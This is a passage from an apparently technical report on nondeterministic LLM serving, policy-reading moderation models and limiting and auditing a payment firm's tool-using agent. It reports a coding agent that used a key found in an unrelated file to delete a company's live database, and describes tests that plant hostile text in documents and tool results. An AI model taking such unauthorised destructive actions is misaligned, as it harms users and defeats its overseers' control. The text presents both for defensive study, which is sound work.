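The model flags a message when the system is quiet but passes the same message when it is busy. Real chips are more precise, so only very close scores switch order. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

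Batch size depends on other users' traffic. In the notation d = f(x, v, u), the rest of the batch is part of u, and the customer cannot see or control it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that the many engineers who blame this variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order are mostly wrong. The company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. If the server received exactly the same batch again, it would give the same answers.

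The company then sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a model with 235 billion parameters. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

To fix this, it rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the new kernels were slower. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

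A model can change its wording and still reach the same decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%), and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A moderation system that behaved this way would make about the same number of mistakes every day, but server load would partly determine which users they affected. A single-word verdict leaves little room for divergence, while models like gpt-oss-safeguard leave much more because they write out their reasoning first.

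### What deterministic serving offers now

The two main open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, both have a setting for this. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta in November 2026. It lists the models vLLM's developers have checked, including gpt-oss-120b, on which OpenAI based its larger moderation model. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes a test that sends one prompt in batches of different sizes and should get the same answer every time.

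Turning on the setting isn't enough, because batch size is only one of the things that vary. A server may also split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same text. The payment firm's requests all begin with the same policy, so reuse would be common. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs' deterministic modes against these variations. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched exactly in every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, which isn't on vLLM's list, all four had mismatches of every kind. These were differences in the raw scores, and many would not have changed the chosen token. The paper also presents a new system and uses software to prove it deterministic, though the proof relies on trusting parts such as the compiler.

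The slowdown from making answers deterministic has shrunk, but it depends heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels could cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new kernels with minimal overhead. Xin and colleagues got within 4% to 17% of the standard time per token by keeping the fast kernels and fixing how the server chooses among them. The payment firm sends short messages and can tolerate even a large slowdown, but a platform checking millions of posts an hour may not be able to.

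Batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical results when the equipment changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results only after fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format of the weights and the way the work was split across chips. All of these belong in v. An auditor who re-runs a decision on next year's chips may get a different answer even if the firm has kept the same model and policy.

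A firm that rents a model from a provider has less control. Microsoft warns users of its hosted models that answers may vary even if the user fixes the random seed and the service reports the same configuration. The firm can at least store each response and replay it later.

### Five models and 480 runs

A study by two IBM researchers might seem to offer an easier solution, using a small model. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions from banks' annual filings, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. Each combination of model and task was run 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. Consistency was measured as the share of runs with identical text.

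| Model | Filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

These results are at temperature zero. The 12.5% figure is 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36.0%. The researchers conclude that inconsistency in very large models comes from their architecture, and that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are the right ones for regulated finance.

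GPT-OSS-120B, as run in the experiment, was much less consistent than the two small models, but this can't show that size was the reason. A claim about size would rest on a sample of only five models, however many times each was run. The models also came from different developers, and one ran on local software while the other four ran on IBM's cloud.

Even the ranking by size is doubtful, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists 117 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active parameters for the moderation version. By active parameters, it is smaller than both models that scored 100%.

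Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B by changing only the kernels. This is stronger evidence against the idea that a model's size determines how consistent its answers are.

The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 16 matching runs out of 16 still give a 95% interval that extends down to 80.6%. A firm choosing a model should run its own prompts far more than 16 times, on the servers it will use and under realistic traffic.

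### Repeatable, correct and still available

Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured "repeatability, not correctness". A model that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable. Qin and colleagues also leave correctness out of their definition of determinism. The payment firm therefore needs to test stability and accuracy separately, using repeated requests for stability and messages with known right answers for accuracy.

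Neither test protects the firm if the provider changes the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 lists a new model under the name "chat-latest", which OpenAI says it will update regularly. A firm that stored only that name in its decision records couldn't tell which model made a decision. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for business use instead. The firm should choose a version with a fixed identifier and run a set of test messages every day, because a sudden change in the answers may be the first sign that the provider has changed something.

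A provider can also withdraw a model. Khatchadourian and Franco mention that Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio service in November 2025 after problems with false statements and misuse by people who weren't developers. Anyone who relied on that service for re-runs could no longer do them, even if the model was deterministic. A firm that downloads the weights avoids this problem, provided it also keeps the software and access to a suitable chip.

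### From matching files to reading policies

Online platforms first automated moderation by comparing each uploaded file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of banned files. The list is finite, and a reviewer can trace every match to one entry, but the method misses anything new. Classifiers, which came next, can recognise new material, but they learn the policy only through examples. Language models can now read the policy itself and apply a rule on the day a moderation team writes it.

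When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it described how it uses this method on its own products. An internal tool called Safety Reasoner checks images and videos step by step and can block them while they are being generated. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

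The older methods are still in use because reading a policy for every item is slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner never sees a post that the classifier misses, so a safety case has to include the classifier's error rate too. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Its account doesn't include the number of wrongful blocks.

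Independent tests found that these models often fail to identify which rules a conversation breaks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third had about 33 rules that used invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the set of rules that were broken.

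| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact agreement is a strict standard because a single misjudged rule makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 rules right in 0.96^16 = 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. So GPT-5.5's fall from 54% to 35% may come mostly from the larger number of rules, but its fall to 13% is too large to explain that way. Other AI models wrote the test and its answers, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the answers they checked, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Newer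 models, such as the GPT-6.2 family, may also do better.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a platform. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it, its score on the second policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one.

The scores also imply that the models often disagreed, because whenever one finds the right set of rules and another doesn't, their answers differ. On the second policy, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the conversations, even allowing for those that GPT-5.5 refused to judge. Two platforms using different models could therefore enforce the same written policy quite differently. This matters in practice because developers have begun to share policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer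 AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a ready-made set for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues found that models matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker agreed with the statement, a common error that matters especially in moderation. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that a chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. A moderation system with this fault might remove a post that quotes abuse in order to report it, so the paired tests should include such posts.

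### Can the model write the statement of reasons?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, with a few exceptions. A model that explains its verdicts can supply only part of what the law requires in these statements.

| What the statement must include | Where the platform can get it |
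|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | The system that carried out the restriction |
| The facts relied on and, where relevant, whether somebody reported the post | The post and the log of reports |
| Any use of automated means | The decision record |
| The law or rule at issue, and why the post breaks it | A draft from the model |
| How to challenge the decision | Standard text |

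If a model writes the whole statement, it may invent details it has no data for, such as whether somebody reported the post. Code should fill in those details from the records.

The explanation of why the post breaks the rule is harder to judge. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision. A platform could reasonably argue that human moderators also find reasons after making up their minds, and that the law requires it to justify the removal, not to describe what happened inside a computer. If the post does break the rule in the statement, the user also has something definite to dispute. But if the model would have flagged the post under any policy, a user who disproves the stated reason has not addressed the actual reason for the removal.

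The platform can test for this by taking a sample of removals, deleting the rule named in each statement from the policy, and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same, the named rule wasn't necessary to it. The post may also break another rule, so a person has to read these cases. In the similar test by Li and colleagues, the verdict stayed the same 18% of the time for the best model and 64% for the worst. At such rates, many of the statements would be unreliable.

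A better design makes the stated reason part of the decision. The model first names a rule and quotes the passage that breaks it. The platform then sends a second request containing only the post, that rule and any exceptions to it, and removes the post only if the second answer confirms the violation. The statement then names a rule that the removal depended on. This adds few requests, because only posts that are about to come down need a second one. The model can still misread the rule both times, so the platform also needs people to check a sample of the statements against the posts.

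## Giving an agent tools: how to limit what it can do

The payment check now sends 485 of its 576 cases to review, and staff have to investigate every payment held there. Most of the work is looking things up, so the firm gives that work to an agent, along with customers' refund requests. The agent has eight tools. Four read records about the customer, past payments, the device and the merchant. The other four change something by sending the customer a message, releasing a held payment, refunding an earlier payment or blocking a card.

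Until now, every payment ended in one of three outcomes, and a wrong score or a missing flag could at worst lead to the wrong outcome. The agent can act several times on a single case, in an order it decides as it goes.

### Counting what an agent can do

If the agent may make up to ten calls, the number of possible sequences of tool names is

8 + 8² + … + 8^10 = (8^11 − 8)/7 = 1,227,133,512

A ninth tool would raise this to about 3.9 billion. A computer could still print the whole list, but it would be of little use, because a tool's name doesn't determine what happens when the agent calls it. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund would look the same in the list. If the refund tool accepts any amount in cents up to $10,000, a single call has a million possible amounts for each payment the agent could refund.

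Testing can't cover this space either. The survey *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an agent for credit-card fraud whose investigations took seven steps on average. Its developers used 500 investigations to evaluate whether it recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently, but they didn't evaluate how it handled attacks. An agent with eight tools has 2,097,152 possible sequences of seven calls, so 500 investigations could cover at most 0.024% of them.

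In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) explains why nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. Earlier automated systems execute a policy that a developer specified. An agent generates its course of action after it receives a goal, so the developer can't list it before releasing the system. But Foster adds that the agent is still limited by its action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing power. The payment firm can therefore list what the agent is able to do, even though it can't list what the agent will do.

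A general-purpose tool takes away that second list too. Examples are a browser, a free-form database query and a *shell*, which runs any command typed into it. There are about 6 × 10^197 possible 100-character shell commands, using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard. More importantly, a shell can do what the other tools do without their limits. Suppose the refund tool rejects anything above $200. If the agent also has a shell and can find a key to the payment system, it can skip the refund tool and send a $5,000 refund itself.

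### A database deleted in nine seconds

Something similar happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with one command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting and recreating a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live data. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and had no records for some of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

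The founder said he had given the agent explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Those rules were text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered keys for a single project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent directly to the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway had also built predefined tools for agents, and Abdelwahab writes that with these "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The incident is a good reason to doubt that, because this agent didn't use the predefined tools, and a short list of tools limits an agent only if it has no other way to do the same things.

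Railway's fix was better than its argument. Every deletion, including the deletion of backups, now waits 48 hours, whichever route the command takes. The delay limits the effect of a delete command whether it comes from a person, a script or an agent, but it only helps if somebody notices the pending deletion within the 48 hours.

*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database software company Prisma, describes a weaker kind of protection. One version of Prisma's software refuses an agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. The software has to detect that a command came from an agent, so an agent it fails to detect gets through. Prisma concludes that warnings aren't enough and that the system should make the catastrophic action impossible to start.

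### Restoring a limit

The payment firm can get back a bounded action space in six steps.

1. List effects instead of tools. The firm writes down everything the agent could change: money leaves a held payment, money returns to a card, a card stops working, a text reaches a customer. It also searches every file and system the agent can reach for keys and passwords, and adds whatever they permit. A search like this at PocketOS would have put "delete the live database" on the list.
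2. Separate reading from writing. The four reading tools use a credential that can't change anything. Of the 1.2 billion sequences, 1,398,100 use only these tools and can't lose money, though they can still expose personal data.
3. Narrow the arguments. The refund tool accepts the identifier of a past payment and nothing else, and it returns the full amount to the card that paid. The message tool offers five standard messages. Lookups cover only the customer in the open case, and the surrounding software fills in the customer number.
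4. Cap amounts and counts, both for each action and over time.
5. Require a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo. Money from a released payment is usually gone for good, so the agent may release only payments under $500, and staff decide the rest.
6. Enforce all of this in ordinary software outside the model. That software holds the credentials and the agent holds none. The agent sends a request, and the software checks it and either carries it out or refuses.

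Suppose the software allows at most one action of each kind per case. The agent can release the payment or leave it on hold, make a refund or not, block the card or not, and send one of five messages or none. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 combinations of effects. A person can read all 48 and ban the ones that make no sense. For example, banning every combination that releases a payment and blocks the card that made it leaves 36.

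The 36 combinations are everything that can happen to a case, but nobody can say in advance which one will happen to a given case, so the firm still cannot enumerate the agent's policy.

These limits have to hold whatever the model writes, so an engineer can test them without the model. A short program takes the agent's place and sends requests the limits should block: refunds on other customers' payments, refunds on payments that don't exist, a thousand messages in a minute. A language model would rarely make most of these requests during a trial, so watching the agent behave well for a month is a much weaker test.

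### Fifty refunds of $200

A $200 cap on each refund does not limit the total an agent can refund unless there is also a limit on how many refunds it can make. Fifty refunds at the cap come to $10,000, and without a second limit the agent can keep issuing more.

A cap of $1,000 a day on total refunds restores a known bound. The agent can make five refunds of $200 or fifty of $20, but the firm loses at most $1,000 that day. The bound doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, what the policy says or what a customer types.

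It does depend on the code that keeps the total, and this code can fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

| Fault | What can happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the agent read the total before any of them updates it | Fifty requests for $200 all find a total of $0 and all pass, at a cost of $10,000 | Send fifty requests at the same moment |
| The total resets at midnight | $1,000 goes out at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01 | Send requests on both sides of midnight |
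| A refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again | The customer receives the money twice | Cut the connection just after a refund |
| The system that keeps the total stops working, and the check treats a missing total as zero | There is no cap at all | Switch that system off |

To prevent the first fault, the software must check the total and set the amount aside in one indivisible step before it pays. A running count that updates a second later, like the one in the fraud rules, isn't enough. Totaling refunds over the past 24 hours instead of the calendar day removes the second fault. Allowing only one refund per payment identifier removes the third, and refusing every refund while the total is missing removes the fourth.

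The firm also has to consider how long a fault could last. If the agent makes $1,000 of bad refunds a day and nobody looks at the accounts for 30 days, the loss is $30,000. Checking the accounts every week would reduce the loss to $7,000 without any change to the agent.

A cap can also delay honest refunds. Suppose the firm normally makes 20 honest refunds a day at an average of $40, for a total of $800. If a merchant goes bankrupt and 100 customers ask for refunds on the same day, the agent can pay 25 of them and the other 75 have to wait for staff. A thief who tricks the agent into making five $200 refunds in the morning also uses up the cap, so later customers have to wait too. Reaching the cap should therefore set off an alarm, because it means there is either an attack or a problem affecting many customers, and staff need to handle both.

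Every other effect needs its own limit. If the agent can release at most $5,000 of held payments a day, its worst daily loss from releases and refunds together is $6,000. Blocked cards have to be counted separately. A limit of 20 blocks an hour still lets the agent leave up to 480 customers a day unable to pay, and the firm has to decide whether it could accept that.

### Harm within the limits

Two permitted actions can together do harm that neither does alone. Suppose the firm adds a ninth tool, which changes a customer's phone number, and one of the five standard messages contains a login code. Both actions are routine, but if the agent changes the number and then sends the code for a thief who claims to be the customer, the thief gets the account. The original eight tools make 22 pairs that include at least one writing tool, few enough for someone to review them all. The new tool adds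 eight more. A review of pairs will still miss harms that need three steps.

Software can do part of this work at run time. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Each step lists the tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, the kind of effect it has, whether it is reversible and what it will cost. The program applies nine fixed rules to detect problems such as a missing permission, an irreversible action or a plan that exceeds its budget. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back to the agent for revision. A typical check takes about a fifth of a millisecond, so it adds very little delay.

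In 100 test cases, the researchers planted hostile text, for example in a document or in the result of an earlier tool call, and paired each case with a harmless one. The program stopped every attack and allowed 99% of the harmless plans. This check worked without recognising the hostile text because the harmful step was visible in the plan.

It did much worse when harmful and harmless requests called for the same tools. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful plans caught, was 0.591 out of 1 on a public test called AgentHarm. It scored 0.949 on the researchers' own test, whose cases came from nine templates. It also scored only 0.5 on harm spread over several steps of a conversation. A version that remembers earlier steps did better on 120 scripted conversations, but Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested it on real ones.

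The payment firm's agent faces the AgentHarm problem all the time. An honest customer and a dishonest one can both say that a $150 parcel never arrived. The agent should refund the first and refuse the second, but the plan looks the same in both cases: read the payment, read the merchant's record, send the refund. The firm can't separate the two cases by limiting the agent's tools, amounts or permissions. A cap only limits how often the firm can wrongly refund a customer.

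Limits also don't stop an agent from failing to act. An agent is always permitted to leave a payment on hold, so one that never released any would pass every test described so far. The firm needs a deadline after which a held payment goes to a member of staff, and it should count how many payments reach that deadline.

### Three ways to divide the work

The $150 parcel claim can go through three different designs.

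In one, the agent decides. It reads the records, weighs the customer's story and makes the refund.

In another design, the agent gathers facts and a rule engine decides. The agent enters on a form whether the courier recorded a delivery, how many days have passed, and how many claims the customer has made this year. A decision table then returns "refund", "refuse" or "ask staff".

In the third design, the agent proposes a refund, and a set of rules checks that the payment belongs to this customer, has not already been refunded and is no more than $200. The rules also check that the refund would keep the day's total within its limit, but they don't check whether the parcel arrived.

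| Guarantee | Agent decides | Agent gathers facts, rule engine decides | Agent proposes, rules check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Lost | Kept from the completed form onward | Kept for the check, lost for the proposal |
| Replayability | Playback only, if the firm stored the run | Re-run of the decision on the stored form, playback for the rest | Re-run of the check on the stored proposal, playback for the rest |
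| Enumerable policy | Lost | Kept for the table | Kept for what the rules permit, lost for what the agent chooses |
| Bounded action space | Lost, unless something else limits the tools | Kept, if the agent can only read | Kept, if nothing bypasses the check |

The second and third designs protect against different things, and a firm can use both by sending the rule engine's decision through the same caps. The third suits work where the firm can't write down the policy but can specify what must never happen.

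Even then, whether the agent "never" breaks a rule depends on how the check handles a violation. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule and its learned risk score is below 0.75, Hossain and colleagues' program asks the user to confirm the plan instead of blocking it. Using the score helped the program choose the right one of its four responses in 64% of test cases, up from 37% with rules alone. But in a safety case for such a system, the firm can claim only that the agent never breaks the rule without a user's consent. The firm itself should also label each tool as reversible or irreversible, because a check that relied on the agent's labels would pass a deletion that the agent had called reversible.

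A large financial company already uses the second design, according to *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, the programme entry for a QCon AI Boston talk. The company's decision tables handle millions of evaluations a day, and agents can use the same tables. When an analyst asks about a customer's risk, the agent collects material from documents, bank systems and internal notes, turns it into the inputs the table needs, and calls the table for the classification. The entry describes the result as "deterministic and fully traceable". The speaker's company sells this kind of system, and the description is true only of the last step. If the agent misreads an internal note, the table will apply its rules consistently to the wrong customer profile.

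### Sound rules and false facts

The payment check shows how this defeats a proof. Suppose the firm lets the agent decide whether a device is new by asking the customer. A thief makes a $1,500 payment from a higher-risk country on a new device and tells the agent that the device is an old phone with a new number. The agent records the device as "known". The table approves payments under $2,000 on known devices, so the payment goes through unless the score, the count or the message rule stops it.

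The claim that the check never approves a payment of $500 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device is still true of the table. A printout of all the cases confirms it, and re-running this payment on the stored facts gives "approve" again. But the firm has proved the claim only for the word in the device column. That was enough when the word came from a device log, but a thief can now supply it.

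*CASE* (2025), which describes an agent that asks digital payment users about suspected scams, gives an idea of how often the facts an agent gathers are wrong. A second component turns each conversation into structured data for the platform's existing enforcement systems. In a check of 3,000 live conversations, this component agreed with human reviewers 83.8% of the time on whether the user had been scammed, and 75.1% of the time on the type of scam. Judged by the reviewers' labels, then, it was wrong about whether there had been a scam in about one in six conversations. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer's label isn't proof of what happened to the user. The data is still useful, and *CASE* projects that it will raise the share of scams detected by 21%.

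That may be acceptable for a system that looks for extra scams, but it would be much worse for one that releases held payments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held payments are scams, the agent misjudges 16.2% of the scams and 16.2% of the genuine payments, and the rule engine releases every payment recorded as genuine. The rule engine would release 16 scams and keep 146 genuine payments on hold, even though it applied its rule correctly every time.

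Ordinary software should fetch all facts that exist in a record, and the agent shouldn't handle those facts at all. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that does this with a connector, which passes permitted fields from the customer's records to a rule engine. A language model then receives the matching rules as evidence, but it still decides whether to answer, ask a question or hand over to a person, so the system protects the facts better than it protects the decision.

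The rule engine can also control which facts the agent must collect. The engine in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), built to assess legal eligibility, generates questions as it works through the rules and traces each result back to the legislation. An agent that answers an engine's questions can't leave out an inconvenient fact unnoticed, but it can still give a false answer.

When the only source for a fact is the customer, the table should record it with a separate value, such as "customer says known", so that a claim never looks the same as an entry in the device log. The firm can then let claims send a payment to review but not release it. But the firm brought in the agent largely to release payments that the check had stopped by mistake, and an agent that can only add to the review queue won't shorten it. A sensible compromise is to accept customers' claims as grounds for releasing payments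 under $500, within the daily total of $5,000, and to compare a random sample of those claims with other evidence each week.

An agent can also be limited to giving advice. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigates a limited set of payments after a fraud model has scored them. It uses predefined tools to look at the transaction, an explanation of the score, connected accounts and similar past cases, then returns a verdict with written reasons. An agent like this can't move money, so the most harm it can do depends on how people or software use its verdict. If a program releases every payment the agent calls genuine, the agent is in effect deciding to release those payments, even if it was designed only to advise.

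### Ranking agents by what they can do

US bank examiners now have a framework that starts from consequences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published it on 4 November 2026 in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is misleading outside the US government. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even an ordinary customer-service agent.

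The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance on model risk leaves out. It suggests that examiners classify a system by the potential consequences of a failure, the "transfer of agency" (how much authority the bank has handed over), and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

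If the payment firm built a twenty-line program that refunds every claim under $200, with no daily cap, the program could pay out almost $200,000 on a day with 1,000 claims. A far more capable model that only drafts letters for staff to send couldn't pay out anything.

The risk factors in the framework include whether a decision is reversible and how wide the system's permissions are, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank could therefore lower an agent's risk without changing the model, by adding a daily cap or an undo period. The framework also suggests that a bank write down, before deployment, what the system may do, what data it may use and when a person must review or suspend it. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and most of its sentences about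 banks use "may" or "could".

Solozobov starts instead from the evidence that a system's architecture can produce, however little the system is allowed to do. He rates multi-agent systems at zero partly because a log of an agent's actions records what changed but not what authorised the change. That rating applies only to systems in which one language-model agent divides up a goal and delegates the parts to others. He excludes tightly constrained agents whose possible actions are fixed in advance, and says these may have some of the same problems but not all. The payment firm's agent, with its 36 permitted combinations, is closer to these constrained agents. The software that checks its requests can also record which rule allowed each action, which supplies some of the evidence of authorisation that an action log lacks.

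The two views mostly address different questions. The OCC's factors indicate how much assurance a system needs, while Solozobov's ratings indicate how much its design can provide. They lead to different conclusions about a complex agent with little power. For losses to the firm, the OCC's approach seems right. If a tested cap limits refunds to $1,000 a day, the firm knows the most it can lose without having to explain any particular refund. But the firm can calculate the consequences only if the limits hold, which depends on the architecture. If an agent has a shell and a key to the whole account, an examiner can't identify a worst case to rank.

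Caps also don't help a customer whom the agent wrongly turns down. A bank risks little money when an agent refuses a loan, but Regulation B requires it to give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. The bank can take those reasons from the matching rule if a rule engine made the decision and the agent gave it true facts. When the agent itself decides, the bank has only the agent's own explanation, and limiting the agent's tools doesn't make that explanation accurate.

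## Recording and re-running an agent's decisions

The payment firm will sometimes have to explain what the agent did in a particular case, and a limit on what the agent can do doesn't provide that explanation. Suppose someone makes a $420 payment from a partner country on a new device. The account is 12 days old, so the table sends the payment to review. The agent reads the device log, the customer's details and their past payments, then sends a standard message asking the customer to confirm. It gets a reply that the phone is the customer's own and releases the payment. The cardholder reports it as fraud 19 days later.

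The firm can re-examine this case by playback, which uses the stored responses, or by re-run, which makes new model calls. Playback shows that the agent released the payment after it received the reply. Re-runs can't establish what happened on the day, but they test whether the agent would release the payment again. If it does so in 27 of 30 re-runs and leaves the payment on hold in three, the outcome depended partly on chance, which playback can't reveal.

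### Playing back a stored run

Playback needs a log of every response. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, open-source software that adds each event to the end of a log and never changes earlier ones. Each entry contains the event's identifier, type, content and time, who or what produced it, and which event caused it. The software computes the current state of a case by reading its log from the start.

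ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During playback, the code around the model runs again and gets the stored response whenever it makes a request whose hash is in the log.

Nakajima's demonstration, which researches three companies for an investor, produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs on the same recorded responses gave identical logs. In strict mode, the software compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, which exposes code that reads the clock or draws a random number without recording it. Nakajima calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. This holds only for the code around the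 model, because the test does not run the model itself.

The firm therefore can't use playback to learn how the agent would behave after a change. If an engineer edits the prompt or switches models, the hash no longer matches and ActiveGraph's default mode makes a fresh call, so playback becomes a re-run from that point. A changed tool is easier to miss, because the hash covers the tool's name and arguments but not its code. If an engineer accidentally removes the $500 limit from the release tool, playback still returns the old response and doesn't reveal the mistake.

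Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a way to replay some steps of an agent's run from the record while running others live with new code. They tried it on six recorded incidents, including one where a tool used an order number as the refund amount. When every step came from the record, the faulty and repaired tools got the same test result because neither actually ran. When the tool ran live, the faulty version failed the test and the repaired one passed in all six incidents.

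They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the live tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test on these recordings could have detected 110 of the changes, often because the recorded input never reached the altered code. A recorded incident tests only one input, so the firm still needs the requests that deliberately test each limit. The experiment used simulated models, so it tested the replay method but not how real agents vary.

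A live step can do damage. If the firm re-ran the $420 case with the real release tool, for example, it could move the money twice. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder that classifies tools by what they can change and needs the operator's explicit permission to run any tool that changes something. By default, playback also ends with an error if the code makes a call that has no stored response or leaves a stored response unused. A firm that stores only hashes of tool results, perhaps to protect customers' data, can't play the run back.

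NovaFabric can also sign a record and have an outside authority timestamp it. The signature proves that someone with a certain key signed the record, and a timestamp from a trusted authority proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but neither proves that the record is complete.

### Why one run doesn't predict another

Old logs can be a poor guide to how a new model would have done, because the new model may soon act differently. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this with agents that fix software. She stopped a run 30% of the way through, rebuilt its environment and let either the same model or a different one continue. A different model followed the logged run for only 3% or 8% of the remaining steps, depending on which model took over, so the rest of the log described situations that never arose in the new run.

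Runs also diverged when the model stayed the same, even at temperature zero. The smaller model repeated only 27% of its remaining steps before the first difference, and the larger one repeated 74%. The models used different number formats, so size may not explain the gap. They also solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the experiment is much better evidence about the steps agents take than about their results.

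One early difference between two runs can change the outcome. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two runs of one model at temperature zero first differed at the 94th token, where one run's plan was to search for a particular piece of code and the other's was to look through the source code. The runs then made different first tool calls, received different information, and ended in opposite results. Batch-invariant serving removes one cause of such differences, but a live tool may still return different data when the agent is re-run.

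If people have fixed the steps of a job in advance, software can work out which stored results survive a change. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, give each step v an identity

k(v) = h(specification of v, inputs of v, identities of the steps v depends on)

where h is a hash function. If the firm changes how it assesses devices, that step gets a new identity, and so does every later step that depends on it. The software runs those again and reuses the rest. This doesn't work for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody knows in advance which later steps will depend on the device.

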